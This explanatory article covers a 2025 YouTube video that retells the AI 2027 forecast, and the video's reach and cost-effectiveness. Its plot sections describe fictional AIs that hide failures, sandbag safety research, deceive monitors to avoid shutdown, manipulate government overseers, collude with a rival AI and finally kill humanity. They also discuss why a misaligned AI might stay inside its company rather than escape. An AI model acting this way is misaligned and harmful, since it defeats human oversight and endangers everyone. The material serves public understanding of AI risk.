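# "AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover", the 2025 video by the YouTube channel Species

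## What is the video, and what story does it retell?

"AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover" is a 37-minute YouTube video that Drew Spartz's channel, Species | Documenting AGI, released around June 2025. It retells *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the story online in April 2025. The written story has two endings, and in the one they thought more likely, almost everyone on Earth is dead by the end of 2030.

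The "AI takeover" of the title means AI systems gaining control of the world in a way humans cannot reverse. In *AI 2027*, the systems that do this are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from what their developers intended. By the end of 2027 they are also superintelligent, or much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A misaligned AI does limited harm if it is weak or if people can monitor it closely, so much of the plot concerns how a company and then a government lose the ability to monitor the AIs.

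### The channel and the video

A copy of the channel's page from 27 August 2025 lists the video as 37:45 long and two months old, which puts its release around June. It was the longest of the 15 videos on the page by ten minutes. The channel describes itself there as "AI news." Judging by their titles, most of the videos are about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. "Researchers Caught Their AI Model Trying to Escape" is typical. Social Discovery's *Species*, a third-party profile of the channel, describes explainers on AI research that focus heavily on potential harms and worst cases. They come out about once every 28 days and average 18 minutes.

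The AI 2027 video's description credits the "Original scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander et al.", according to *AI Takeover*, a machine-generated page that collects video listings. In *Yes, AI Will Take Your Job. But What Happens NEXT Is Worse*, a later video from the same channel, a narrator speaks directly to the viewer, promises a step-by-step explanation and introduces the video as a scenario. This suggests how the channel usually presents its videos, but it is only indirect evidence of how the AI 2027 video is told.

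Two other videos are easy to confuse with this one. The first is "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", a film of the same scenario from AI in Context, the channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which presents the film in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. The notice for a discussion event, *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?*, lists that film at 35 minutes and the Species video at 37. The second is Species' follow-up, "How AI Takeover Could Happen In 2 Years: A Scenario", which retells a story by Joshua Clymer instead.

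### Who wrote AI 2027, and how

Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Lifland, a forecaster, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, worked on the project part-time. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. In *Our first project AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project describes its mission as helping to make AGI go well.

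Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that the first draft dated from early 2024, more than a year before publication. He credited Kokotajlo with the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative, and Dean with the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander spent far less time on the scenario than the others, but Lifland thought he was probably a very large part of its success.

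The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded that version and started again. They drew on around 25 tabletop exercises, a form of wargame, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance or technical AI research. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and standard test scores. From 2027 onwards, they write, AI begins to speed up AI research and the trends become much harder to project. The two endings therefore rest less on trends and more on the wargames and the authors' judgement.

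### The story up to October 2027

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, a name invented to avoid singling out a real firm. OpenBrain tries to build AI that is good at AI research, so that each model helps make the next. The AI 2027 scenario measures the effect with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 with the model Agent-1 in early 2026, 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, 10 with Agent-3 by June, and about 50 with Agent-4 in September. Overall progress rises less steeply, because roughly half of it comes from adding computing power, which the AIs do not speed up.

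In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government pools the country's researchers under DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In *AI 2027*, about 25 servers each leak around 4% of the file, and the whole theft takes under two hours. From then on, DeepCent is close enough that Washington sees any pause at OpenBrain as handing China the lead.

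Agent-3, the next model, reasons in long strings of numbers called "neuralese" instead of written English, which researchers could read. It also flatters its users and hides its failures. Its honesty scores improve with training, but OpenBrain cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

Misalignment becomes dangerous with Agent-4. OpenBrain has trained it mainly to succeed at hard tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. The training produces drives to do AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, with almost no concern for what humans want. AI 2027 cautions that this description risks anthropomorphism. In September 2027 Agent-3, acting as monitor, notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to the model, as though it had been putting effort into doing the work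 badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover where the task gives no reason for them.

None of this is proof, and OpenBrain's safety team asks for Agent-4 to be shelved while it looks for some. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and after the outcry the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. In October the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story divides according to its decision. The worried researchers argue that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

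### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, including some retraining and a change to the document that sets out how its models should behave, and the warning signs stop. The underlying problem remains, and Agent-4 is now more careful. Agent-4 does most of the company's research, so the vote also leaves it in charge of designing its successor.

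In many earlier takeover stories, the AI escapes at this point, but Agent-4 stays inside its company. Lifland explained why on AXRP. The leading companies own most of the chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones still inside, and people would turn against it if they discovered the escape. An AI that stays gets to use the company's computers, and over time it can influence the company's decisions and then the government's. He conceded that escape looks better for an AI that cannot pass its goals on to the next model. The calculation may also change if several companies are equally advanced, which he now considers more likely than one company having a clear lead, as in the story.

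In November 2027, Agent-4 has the same problem its makers had, which is how to give a new AI the right goals. It isn't even sure what its own goals are, so it builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland why an AI should succeed at the first attempt where humans had failed. Lifland mainly answered that Agent-4 can put far more work into the problem. It amounts to 300,000 superhuman researchers running at 60 times human speed, which he guessed was at least a thousand times more thinking than people could do. It also holds back some capabilities research to give itself more time. This answer assumes that more thinking can solve the problem, and Lifland said he was uncertain about the other proposed reasons why AIs might find it easier.

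By this point, OpenBrain still monitors Agent-5, but the monitoring is ineffective. Agent-2 and Agent-3 aren't capable enough to understand what Agent-5 does, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side.

*Influence over government, late 2027.* Agent-5 has access to the company's email and internal messages, and learns which evidence would make the committee slow down and which would earn Agent-5 more freedom. The committee never sees evidence of the first kind. China, frightened by its own researchers' argument that AI is misaligned, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the President agrees with them. By December, ministers, generals and leading members of Congress are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day.

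Agent-5 gains influence by giving excellent advice, trading favours and lobbying, without hypnotising anyone. The AI 2027 scenario maintains that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at this than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. People could still switch it off if it tried an open coup, so it prefers to become indispensable first. According to AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, more than two years before anyone dies.

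*The robot economy, 2028.* Agent-5 still needs robots to replace human workers. Humans run the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that turned on them too early would lose its supply of electricity and chips. Agent-5 uses the arms race to get the robots built. It persuades the US military that DeepCent's models are designing terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries open special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual rules do not apply. Displaced workers build the first factories, with AI instructing them minute by minute. Most of the output goes into building more factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

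Left to itself, such an economy would double in about a year, while the human economy takes roughly twenty. "AI 2027" bases this estimate on modern car factories, which already make their own weight in cars in less than a year. The true doubling time is hard to guess, according to the scenario, and could be far shorter.

In 2029, two heavily armed powers run by AIs face each other, and a war would endanger what both AIs are after. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is misaligned too, and has understood since early 2028 what Agent-5 is up to because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two AIs make a deal at the humans' expense and present it as a peace treaty. Both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose stated goal is for both nations to flourish. International monitors watch as new chips replace the old ones, but Consensus-1's actual goals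 are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs. The treaty ends the arms race and removes the only rival that could have checked either system.

Consensus-1 then waits until 2030, while diseases and poverty disappear and people grow more trusting with each quiet week. Lifland explains that waiting carries little risk because humans are very unlikely to take back control, and that Consensus-1 wants to be quite certain its industry can run without them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander likewise explains the date by saying that a misaligned AI moves against humans once it has automated enough of the economy to survive alone.

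By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving only the land that people occupy. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around them. In the middle of the year it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread without symptoms, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. The AI kills humans because they are in the way and nothing in its goals gives it a reason to spare them. This last step follows less clearly than the earlier ones, since keeping some humans alive would use very little of such a powerful AI's resources, and Lifland himself puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below one half.

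### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside researchers, and questions the copies separately until their lies contradict one another. With that evidence, it shuts the system down. It then builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English so that people can read what it is planning, and uses it to develop successors that do share the intended goals. To protect OpenBrain's lead in the meantime, the President makes the trailing American companies sell it most of their computing power. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, under human direction. The American AI again makes a deal with a misaligned Chinese AI, but this time the American AI is aligned. People go on to settle the solar system, though a small committee of executives and officials holds a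 worrying amount of power. The AI Futures Project calls the result "utopia (sort of)". The authors added this branch after finishing the race ending, partly, Lifland said, because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They tried for some time to write a version that would still end well if alignment took longer than two or three months, but found nothing that seemed realistic. They do not offer the branch as a plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors were calling instead for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China.

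## How faithful is the video to AI 2027?

There appears to be no published transcript of the Species video, and the other written sources (a title, a running time and one line of description) leave most of this question open. A proper comparison would check whether the video keeps the order and dates of events, how it presents the October 2027 vote, why its Agent-4 deceives people, how humanity dies, whether the slowdown ending appears, and whether viewers hear about the authors' doubts. Watching the video alongside the scenario would settle all of these points.

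The video's description credits Kokotajlo and Alexander, so Spartz presented the story as other people's work. *AI Takeover* reproduces only that credit and the start of a link, so it is unclear whether a list of sources followed. The description of a later Spartz video, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, links to a document of "Detailed sources", but that doesn't show whether he provided one in June 2025.

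The video's running time suggests that it is an abridgement. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), a film about the same scenario, lasts about eight minutes, and its captions come to 1,280 words, or roughly 156 words a minute. At that pace, the 37:45 that Species | Documenting AGI lists for its video would hold just under 6,000 words. The written scenario, with its explanatory boxes, runs to well over 10,000 words by the end of the race ending alone, which would fit only if the narrator talked extremely fast. The notice for the discussion event *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?* also describes the video as a summary. In *Our first project*, AI Futures Project wrote that summaries "don't really do it justice", because the point had been to work things out step by step. Still, Spartz had more than four times as long as the BBC, enough to keep a good deal of the reasoning if he chose to.

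The "AI Takeover" in the video's title describes the race ending, so someone who read only the title would not learn that AI 2027 has a second ending. The title alone doesn't show that the video leaves that ending out. The word "realistic" is easier to test, because the scenario's authors wrote and spoke at length about how likely they thought their story was.

### Did the authors think it was realistic?

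Spartz was in one sense faithful to AI 2027 in presenting it as a forecast. Its authors gave predictive accuracy as their goal, and in April 2025 they called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had wanted to write a scenario they believed was realistic, and thought it "kind of crazy" that nobody else had.

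The authors describe *AI 2027* as their "best guess", and they built it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. A story made this way can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely. For example, if a story had ten steps, and each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten would happen is about 11%. So the scenario can be more plausible to the authors than the alternatives they considered and still be improbable. Kokotajlo made a similar point on the Lawfare podcast, where he called *AI 2027* a scenario forecast and just one of many. The authors also write that they are not particularly attached to this version, having explored many other branches, and they compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

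The main text gives no probability for the race ending, but it does explain how the authors wrote both endings. For the race ending, they followed what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same decision and looked for the most likely route to a result in which humans stay in control. The race ending is therefore closer to a prediction, while the slowdown ending describes how things could still go well. A retelling that gave only the race ending would keep the part the authors considered more likely but omit their view that the October decision could have gone the other way and that slowing down was the better choice. Confidence also varies within the race ending. Its most memorable event is the AI killing everyone, but co-author Lifland puts the probability that a misaligned AI would do this after a takeover below one half.

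The authors are open about how wide their uncertainty is on several other points:

- *Speed.* During 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The authors call this roughly their median guess, but think it could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. That would stretch the year to five years or shrink it to about ten weeks.
- *Goals.* They write that there is no consensus on what goals early AGIs would have. Their account of Agent-4's motives is one specific hypothesis, which they chose because the project called for concreteness.
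- *Strategy.* From October 2027 they are guessing at the plans of systems more capable than people, which they liken to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Most of these admissions are in expandable boxes beside the narrative. A narrator could skip every box without changing the plot, but the audience would then hear the story told with far more confidence than its authors had.

The scenario form adds to this. Lifland said on AXRP that one attraction of a scenario is that it feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument. That is a good reason to write one, but a wrong scenario would feel just as real. "Realistic" in a video title can easily mean only that the story is vivid and detailed. *AI Takeover* also lists "72-Hour AI Takeover: A Realistic Scenario" and "The Most Realistic AI Takeover Scenario (91% Accurate So Far)", so the word seems fairly standard in titles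 for this type of video.

### The authors' dates, then and since

AI 2027 is named after its authors' modal year, the single year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. A median can be later than the mode because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but could not arrive before the forecast was made, so the possible dates extend much further after 2027 than before it. Someone can therefore consistently think that 2027 is the most likely year and that AGI will probably take longer.

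When Alexander introduced the project on Astral Codex Ten, he answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AIs rapidly speed up AI research, had moved from 2027 to 2028 between the project's start in summer 2024 and its publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because it was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. So when Spartz released the video, the scenario it was based on had events arriving sooner than any team member's median. This is probably the largest gap between what the team believed and what a viewer might infer from seeing "AI 2027" and "realistic" together in the title.

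For a while, the forecast dates kept moving later. In an interview recorded in September 2025, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours summarised Kokotajlo's position as AGI possibly arriving by 2029, though the published introduction to the interview still described the scenario as AGI by 2027 and takeover by 2030. On 22 November 2025, about five months after the Species video came out, the authors added a note to the top of the AI 2027 website "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, and that 2027 had been their modal year, with somewhat later medians.

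In 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier again. This supports the title's claim that the scenario is "realistic" on timing, but offers much less support for the rest of the story. A shorter timeline is no reason to expect a 6–4 vote, a treaty between two misaligned AIs or a dozen biological weapons. Lifland has also moved away from one of the plot's premises, that a single company has a clear lead.

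### How two other retellings changed the story

AI 2027 is long and full of dates, and journalists have made mistakes in describing it. The two examples below show how much a small change can alter the argument, and anyone can check them against the original. They are not evidence about the Species video, which may contain neither error.

In June 2025, the news site UNILAD Tech wrongly reported that the race ending leads to an all-out war between the United States and China. The error is understandable, since the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, and by 2029 both countries have many new weapons. But the two AIs do not want to fight each other, and they arrange a peace treaty instead. The mistake reverses the lesson of the episode, because a treaty would be the obvious remedy for the danger of war between states, whereas in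 AI 2027 the two AIs use the treaty to merge their interests, which leaves their joint successor without a rival.

The BBC film depicts the treaty accurately but becomes inaccurate soon afterwards. Its dates match the original's up to 2029, and later ones are off by five years or more.

| Event | *AI 2027* | BBC World Service |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Peace deal | 2029 | 2029 |
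| Most humans killed | Mid-2030 | 2035 in the chapter list, "mid-2030s" in the narration |
| AI spreads into space | As the new decade begins, with vast rings of satellites by 2035 | By 2040 |

The captions are automatic, so "mid-2030s" might have been a transcription error, but the chapter list also gives 2035. The most likely explanation is that someone misread "mid-2030" as "mid-2030s". That may have led to the next mistake. In AI 2027, robots spread through the solar system as "the new decade dawns", and a reader who had placed the extinction in 2035 would take the new decade to be the one starting in 2040.

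The five-year error changes the pace of the ending, even in a story this speculative. The BBC World Service narrator says that years go by while humanity is happy with its AI leaders. In the original, the killing comes in the year after the treaty, and AI 2027 describes even that wait as unusually long by human standards. The error makes the story less alarming, so retellings of frightening material do not always become more sensational.

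A second change in the BBC film matters more to the argument. According to its narrator, the safety team catches Agent-4 secretly working to build a successor aligned to its own goals. In AI 2027, the team has only circumstantial evidence, and only the reader learns what Agent-4 is planning. The October decision is hard because the evidence is weak. If the company had caught Agent-4 in the act, carrying on would simply be reckless. AI 2027 warns that reasonable people could talk themselves into carrying on when they have no proof.

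The film also drops most of the explanation for why the AI deceives anyone. Its Agent-4 seems interested only in gaining knowledge, and cares less about ethics than its predecessors did. AI 2027 describes a gradual process, in which training first succeeds in giving the model the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training to complete difficult tasks then weakens that identity. The model comes to count convenient phrasing as honest, and begins to accept lying if a task requires it. It also learns that information and resources are useful for almost any task. At first it pursues them in order to be a better assistant, but repeating that reasoning every time uses computation, so it gradually drops the reasoning and keeps pursuing them. By the time of Agent-4, the collective of copies wants things its makers do not, and it hides this to avoid being shut down. Without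 these steps, the AI appears simply to turn bad, and viewers can judge only whether that sounds believable.

The film handles the slowdown ending better. Near the end of the film's eight minutes, Larsen explains how the company goes back to a more trusted model and uses it to solve alignment. He adds that so much power in the hands of such a small group would still be a "really, really scary situation". The film also includes an outside critic, Gary Marcus, who doubts the story will happen as written. But it leaves out the authors' own doubt. Its narrator repeatedly says that the paper "predicts" events, and never mentions that the dates were earlier than the authors' medians. A viewer would think that the authors were confident of this timetable and only their critics questioned it.

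## How many people watched it, and what did that attention cost?

The Species video had 2.86 million views by 27 August 2025, about two months after its release. That was roughly half of the 5.5 million or so total views on the 12 videos, out of 15, for which the channel, Species | Documenting AGI, showed counts that day. The median of the other 11 was 220,000 views, and the next most popular, "Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029", had 670,000.

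The number of people who watched is harder to know, because YouTube counts views and some people watch a video more than once. It was probably somewhat under the video's 2.86 million views in August, and it can only have grown since. The channel had 73,400 subscribers at the time, or one for every 39 views, so most of the views came from people who did not follow it and presumably found the video through YouTube's recommendations or a shared link.

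### The channel before and after

Species seems to have been growing before the AI 2027 video came out. The videos that were six or seven months old in August had between 16,000 and 27,000 views each, while those three or four months old had 320,000 and 670,000. Some of those views may have come from people who discovered the channel through AI 2027 and then watched its older videos. Of the videos released after AI 2027, the takeover story adapted from Joshua Clymer had the most views by August, with 610,000 in about a month.

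By December 2025 the channel had about 224,000 subscribers, three times as many as in August. Much of that growth probably came from a different video, "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown", which Social Discovery dates to 1 October. That video, rather than the AI 2027 one, is almost certainly the Species video that reached 8 million views in three weeks. A commenter on Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a study of AI safety channels, linked to a new Species video that was doing even better than the 80,000 Hours film. Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) includes a transcript under the same link, which opens with AI models blackmailing and trying to kill an employee. Spartz has since returned to scenarios, most recently with "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War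 - A Realistic Scenario" in May 2026.

### How much of it did people watch?

A view can last a few seconds or the full 37 minutes, so Abramovitch and Chen counted viewer-minutes instead. One viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. They first assumed that the average view of a Species video covered half of it. Spartz told them that 30–35% was more realistic, and then sent his raw data. With 33%, the sum for the AI 2027 video is:

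2.86 million views × 37.75 minutes × 0.33 ≈ 36 million viewer-minutes, or about 594,000 hours

The 33% figure is typical of the channel, but nobody has published a measurement for this video. The true share may be lower, since viewers tend to watch a smaller share of longer videos. 80,000 Hours measured 29% for its own 35-minute film, and at that rate the Species total would be about 522,000 hours. If 33% also holds for the other videos, this one accounts for half the views on the 12 videos and about two-thirds of the watch time, because it is much longer than the rest.

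If the average view covered 33% of the video, it lasted about twelve and a half minutes, and no more than about a third of views can have been complete. So at most around 940,000 views reached the closing minutes by late August, and probably far fewer did.

### What Spartz spent and earned

Spartz told Abramovitch that he had spent $100,000 on all the videos on his channel. He had also put in about a year of work, which they valued at another $100,000, for a total of $200,000. Abramovitch counted unpaid time for every creator because they could have used it for something else, and because a channel could otherwise look cheap while its owner went without a salary.

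There is no separate cost figure for the AI 2027 video, but it can be roughly estimated. Dividing $200,000 equally among 15 videos gives about $13,000 each. If cost rises with running time, this video's share is about $31,000. Neither method is very good, because a script can take weeks whatever its length. Charging the channel's entire cost to this video gives an upper limit of 34 cents per hour watched.

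The video earned back some of its cost through advertising. In the discussion under the study, one creator reported making roughly $7 per 1,000 views on a "longest video of 40 minutes". This was almost certainly Spartz, because the longest Species video is the one on AI 2027, and Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, credited him with the argument about advertising rates that the comment continues. At that rate, the video's 2.86 million views would have earned about $20,000 by late August. That is between the two cost estimates, so the video may have paid for itself within two months. The creator also wrote that sponsorship usually brings in five to ten times as much as YouTube's own advertising, but it is unclear whether this video had a sponsor.

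### The other AI 2027 film

80,000 Hours' film "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" reached a larger audience at a much higher cost. It was the first full video on a new channel, and its makers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. In a retrospective from 24 December, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 8.9 million views, 1.4 million hours of watch time and about 197,000 new subscribers. In the first half of 2026, 80,000 Hours announced that the film had passed 10 million views.

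Aric Floyd, who presents the 80,000 Hours video, told Abramovitch that it cost about $126,000, with $50,750 in direct spending and $75,200 in staff time. The retrospective puts the total at about $160,000. Direct spending is about the same in both, so the difference is in how 80,000 Hours accounted for staff time.

| | Species | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 2.86 million (August 2025) | 8.9 million (December 2025) |
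| Average share watched | About 33%, typical of the channel | 29%, measured |
| Hours watched | About 594,000, estimated | 1.4 million |
| Cost | $13,000–31,000, estimated share of the channel's total | About $160,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | 2–5 cents | 11 cents |

The table makes Species look more cost-effective than it was, because it counts the channel's biggest success up to that point and omits the cost of its less popular videos. Michael Dickens, another commenter on the study, calculated 36 views per dollar for 80,000 Hours and 35 for Species. His comparison favors 80,000 Hours, because it uses a single hit for that channel and the whole catalogue for Species.

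A fairer comparison would include the second 80,000 Hours film, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which had 2.7 million views and cost 39 cents per hour watched. Together, the two films cost about 18 cents per hour. The whole Species channel cost about 23 cents, assuming viewers watched a third of every video and leaving out the three videos without counts. Spartz's videos were cheaper to make than the films, but cost about the same per hour watched. Neither is clearly ahead, because the numbers are rough and the 80,000 Hours figures are four months later.

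The subject probably helped both of them. 80,000 Hours lists the topic among the main reasons for its video's success, and notes that the BBC's film was also an outlier and that the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan's video on the scenario did 8.1 times as well as her average. The Species video had 13 times the median views of the channel's other videos. 80,000 Hours had other advantages, including a newsletter with 500,000 recipients and continual testing of titles and thumbnails. But several very different channels did unusually well with the same story, so some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote it. The costs above exclude the work that Kokotajlo and his colleagues put into AI 2027, which both channels could use for free.

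### Is a minute of viewing a good measure?

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, which is to work out how much good each dollar does. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds AI safety videos, and Abramovitch helps decide where some of its money goes. They began with YouTube because the figures were easy to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

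Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The three weights are matters of judgement. Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population and higher for someone with more influence, money or relevant talent. Qf, or fidelity, measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message compared with a minute of the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. A video has a Qf of 0.5 if someone would trade two minutes of it for one minute of an average Miles video. Qm ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

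According to Trazzi, Abramovitch gave Spartz's videos a fidelity weight of 0.5. The adjusted total also depends heavily on the other two weights. If Qm is 1 and the audience weight is 2, the lowest Abramovitch gave any channel, the AI 2027 video's 36 million viewer-minutes remain 36 million after adjustment. With an audience weight of 6, which he gave to technical podcasts, they become about 107 million.

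By this measure, Species was among the most cost-effective channels in the study, along with the podcast Cognitive Revolution. Abramovitch estimated that good channels produce 150–300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, and paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about 8. The gap is partly due to the quality adjustment, which raises only the first figure. Newspapers compare better with these channels. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, estimated 254 minutes of reading per dollar before adjusting for quality, though he thought his readership figures might be too high.

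Trazzi objected to the weights, which put his own YouTube channel at one-sixtieth of Miles's. Abramovitch replied that he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and that all of them had named Miles first. He met most of these people at two social venues, which he admitted tilted the sample towards San Francisco and people interested in AI safety. He encouraged critics to put their own weights into his spreadsheet. A reader of the newsletter version, Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, suggested using Anthropic's videos as the reference instead, since Miles is at the top of the range. That would scale every channel's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Chen said that he and Abramovitch trusted the ranking more than any idea of what one quality-adjusted minute is worth.

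Even the ranking depended on some poor data. Miles calculated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, because it overestimated his funding and left out the videos he made for another channel. The estimate for Species is less likely to contain this kind of error, since Spartz supplied his own viewing figures.

Dickens's more basic complaint was that the measure favours long videos. He suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters much less than the first. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch agreed that later minutes are worth a little less, but asked when anyone had last acted on a video under a minute long. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes.

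Advertising revenue offers a rough check on the value of extra minutes, because advertisers have to decide what a viewer's time is worth to them. Spartz earned about $4 per 1,000 views on a ten-minute video and $7 on the 40-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. He attributed this to the number of advertisements YouTube shows, and thought the value of extra minutes did not fall very steeply. If it falls as fast as his income per minute did, counting minutes overstates the AI 2027 video's value relative to the channel's shorter ones. Species still does well either way. When Dickens ranked ten channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's short TikTok clips came first by a wide margin and Species came third. When he used the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes, Species came second, just behind 80,000 Hours.

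None of these rankings measures what viewers did afterwards. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out when the aim is to prevent malaria. Abramovitch accepted that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments, but defended viewing time as an imperfect proxy for engagement. 80,000 Hours, which has the same difficulty with its own film, guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so the equivalent of one hour's reading could have cost it anything from 33 cents to $33.

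## Did the video affect public debate about AI?

AI 2027 was already well known when Spartz released his video. About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and *AI CEO*, a YouTube round-up of AI news, gave it a chapter that spring. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a long conversation between its columnist Douthat (2025) and Kokotajlo. Vice President JD Vance said the same month that he had read the scenario, as 80,000 Hours mentioned when it introduced its own film. The Species video came out around June, so it can't have brought AI 2027 to the attention of the *Times* or the White House, but it could take the idea to people who had missed it.

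Other adaptations soon followed, including an 80,000 Hours film in July, a BBC World Service film on 1 August, and a 15-minute version by Mithuna Yoganathan for her channel, Looking Glass Universe. The Species video probably did not inspire the 80,000 Hours film, which took about nine weeks to make and so must have been started by May. The BBC wrote in its film's description that the scenario had "spurred many viral videos". It did not name any, but the Species video, with over two million views, is presumably one of them.

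The debate was also mostly American. In the BBC's *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?*, a Nigerian Pidgin article that accompanied the film, Yundan Gong of King's College London says that Chinese discussion of AI 2027 took place mainly on informal forums and personal blogs, which treated it as close to science fiction.

### Traces of the video

The only documented use of the Species video is as optional preparation for a discussion event called *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?* The organisers asked people to read the full scenario or watch one of three videos, by Species, 80,000 Hours and Looking Glass Universe, then meet at a venue called The Wharf to discuss how seriously to take the scenario and what to do in response. Some attendees may have watched one of the other videos instead.

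It appears that no newspaper has covered the video, no politician has mentioned it, and none of the scenario's authors has commented on it publicly. When Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo, she referred to "video adaptations with millions of views", but the one she played was made by her colleagues.

In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) quoted Spartz in an article about groups that recruit online creators to talk about AI risk. The article names his channel but not this video. It reports that he had decided to move from AI industry news to narrative videos, including some about how superhuman AI could take over. He said that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". The AI 2027 video was his biggest success in the summer of 2025, so it may well have encouraged the change, though he does not say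 so. He has also had some influence on other creators. 80,000 Hours thanked him, among others, for support and advice as it started making videos.

Mistakes can show which retelling a writer relied on. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post by the neurologist Steven Novella, everything is wrongly said to be over "by the mid 2030s", and the AI kills people after deciding that they are "holding them back". The BBC film makes the same dating error, and the BBC World Service narrator also speaks of humans "holding it back", so Novella probably took at least part of the story from the BBC. In India, Kanchwala's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* (2025) drew on the BBC openly, telling readers of the *Free Press Journal* to watch its footage. The same check for Species would require knowing what is distinctive about its version, but in these two cases a large broadcaster's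 retelling shaped the coverage.

### Why tell it as a story?

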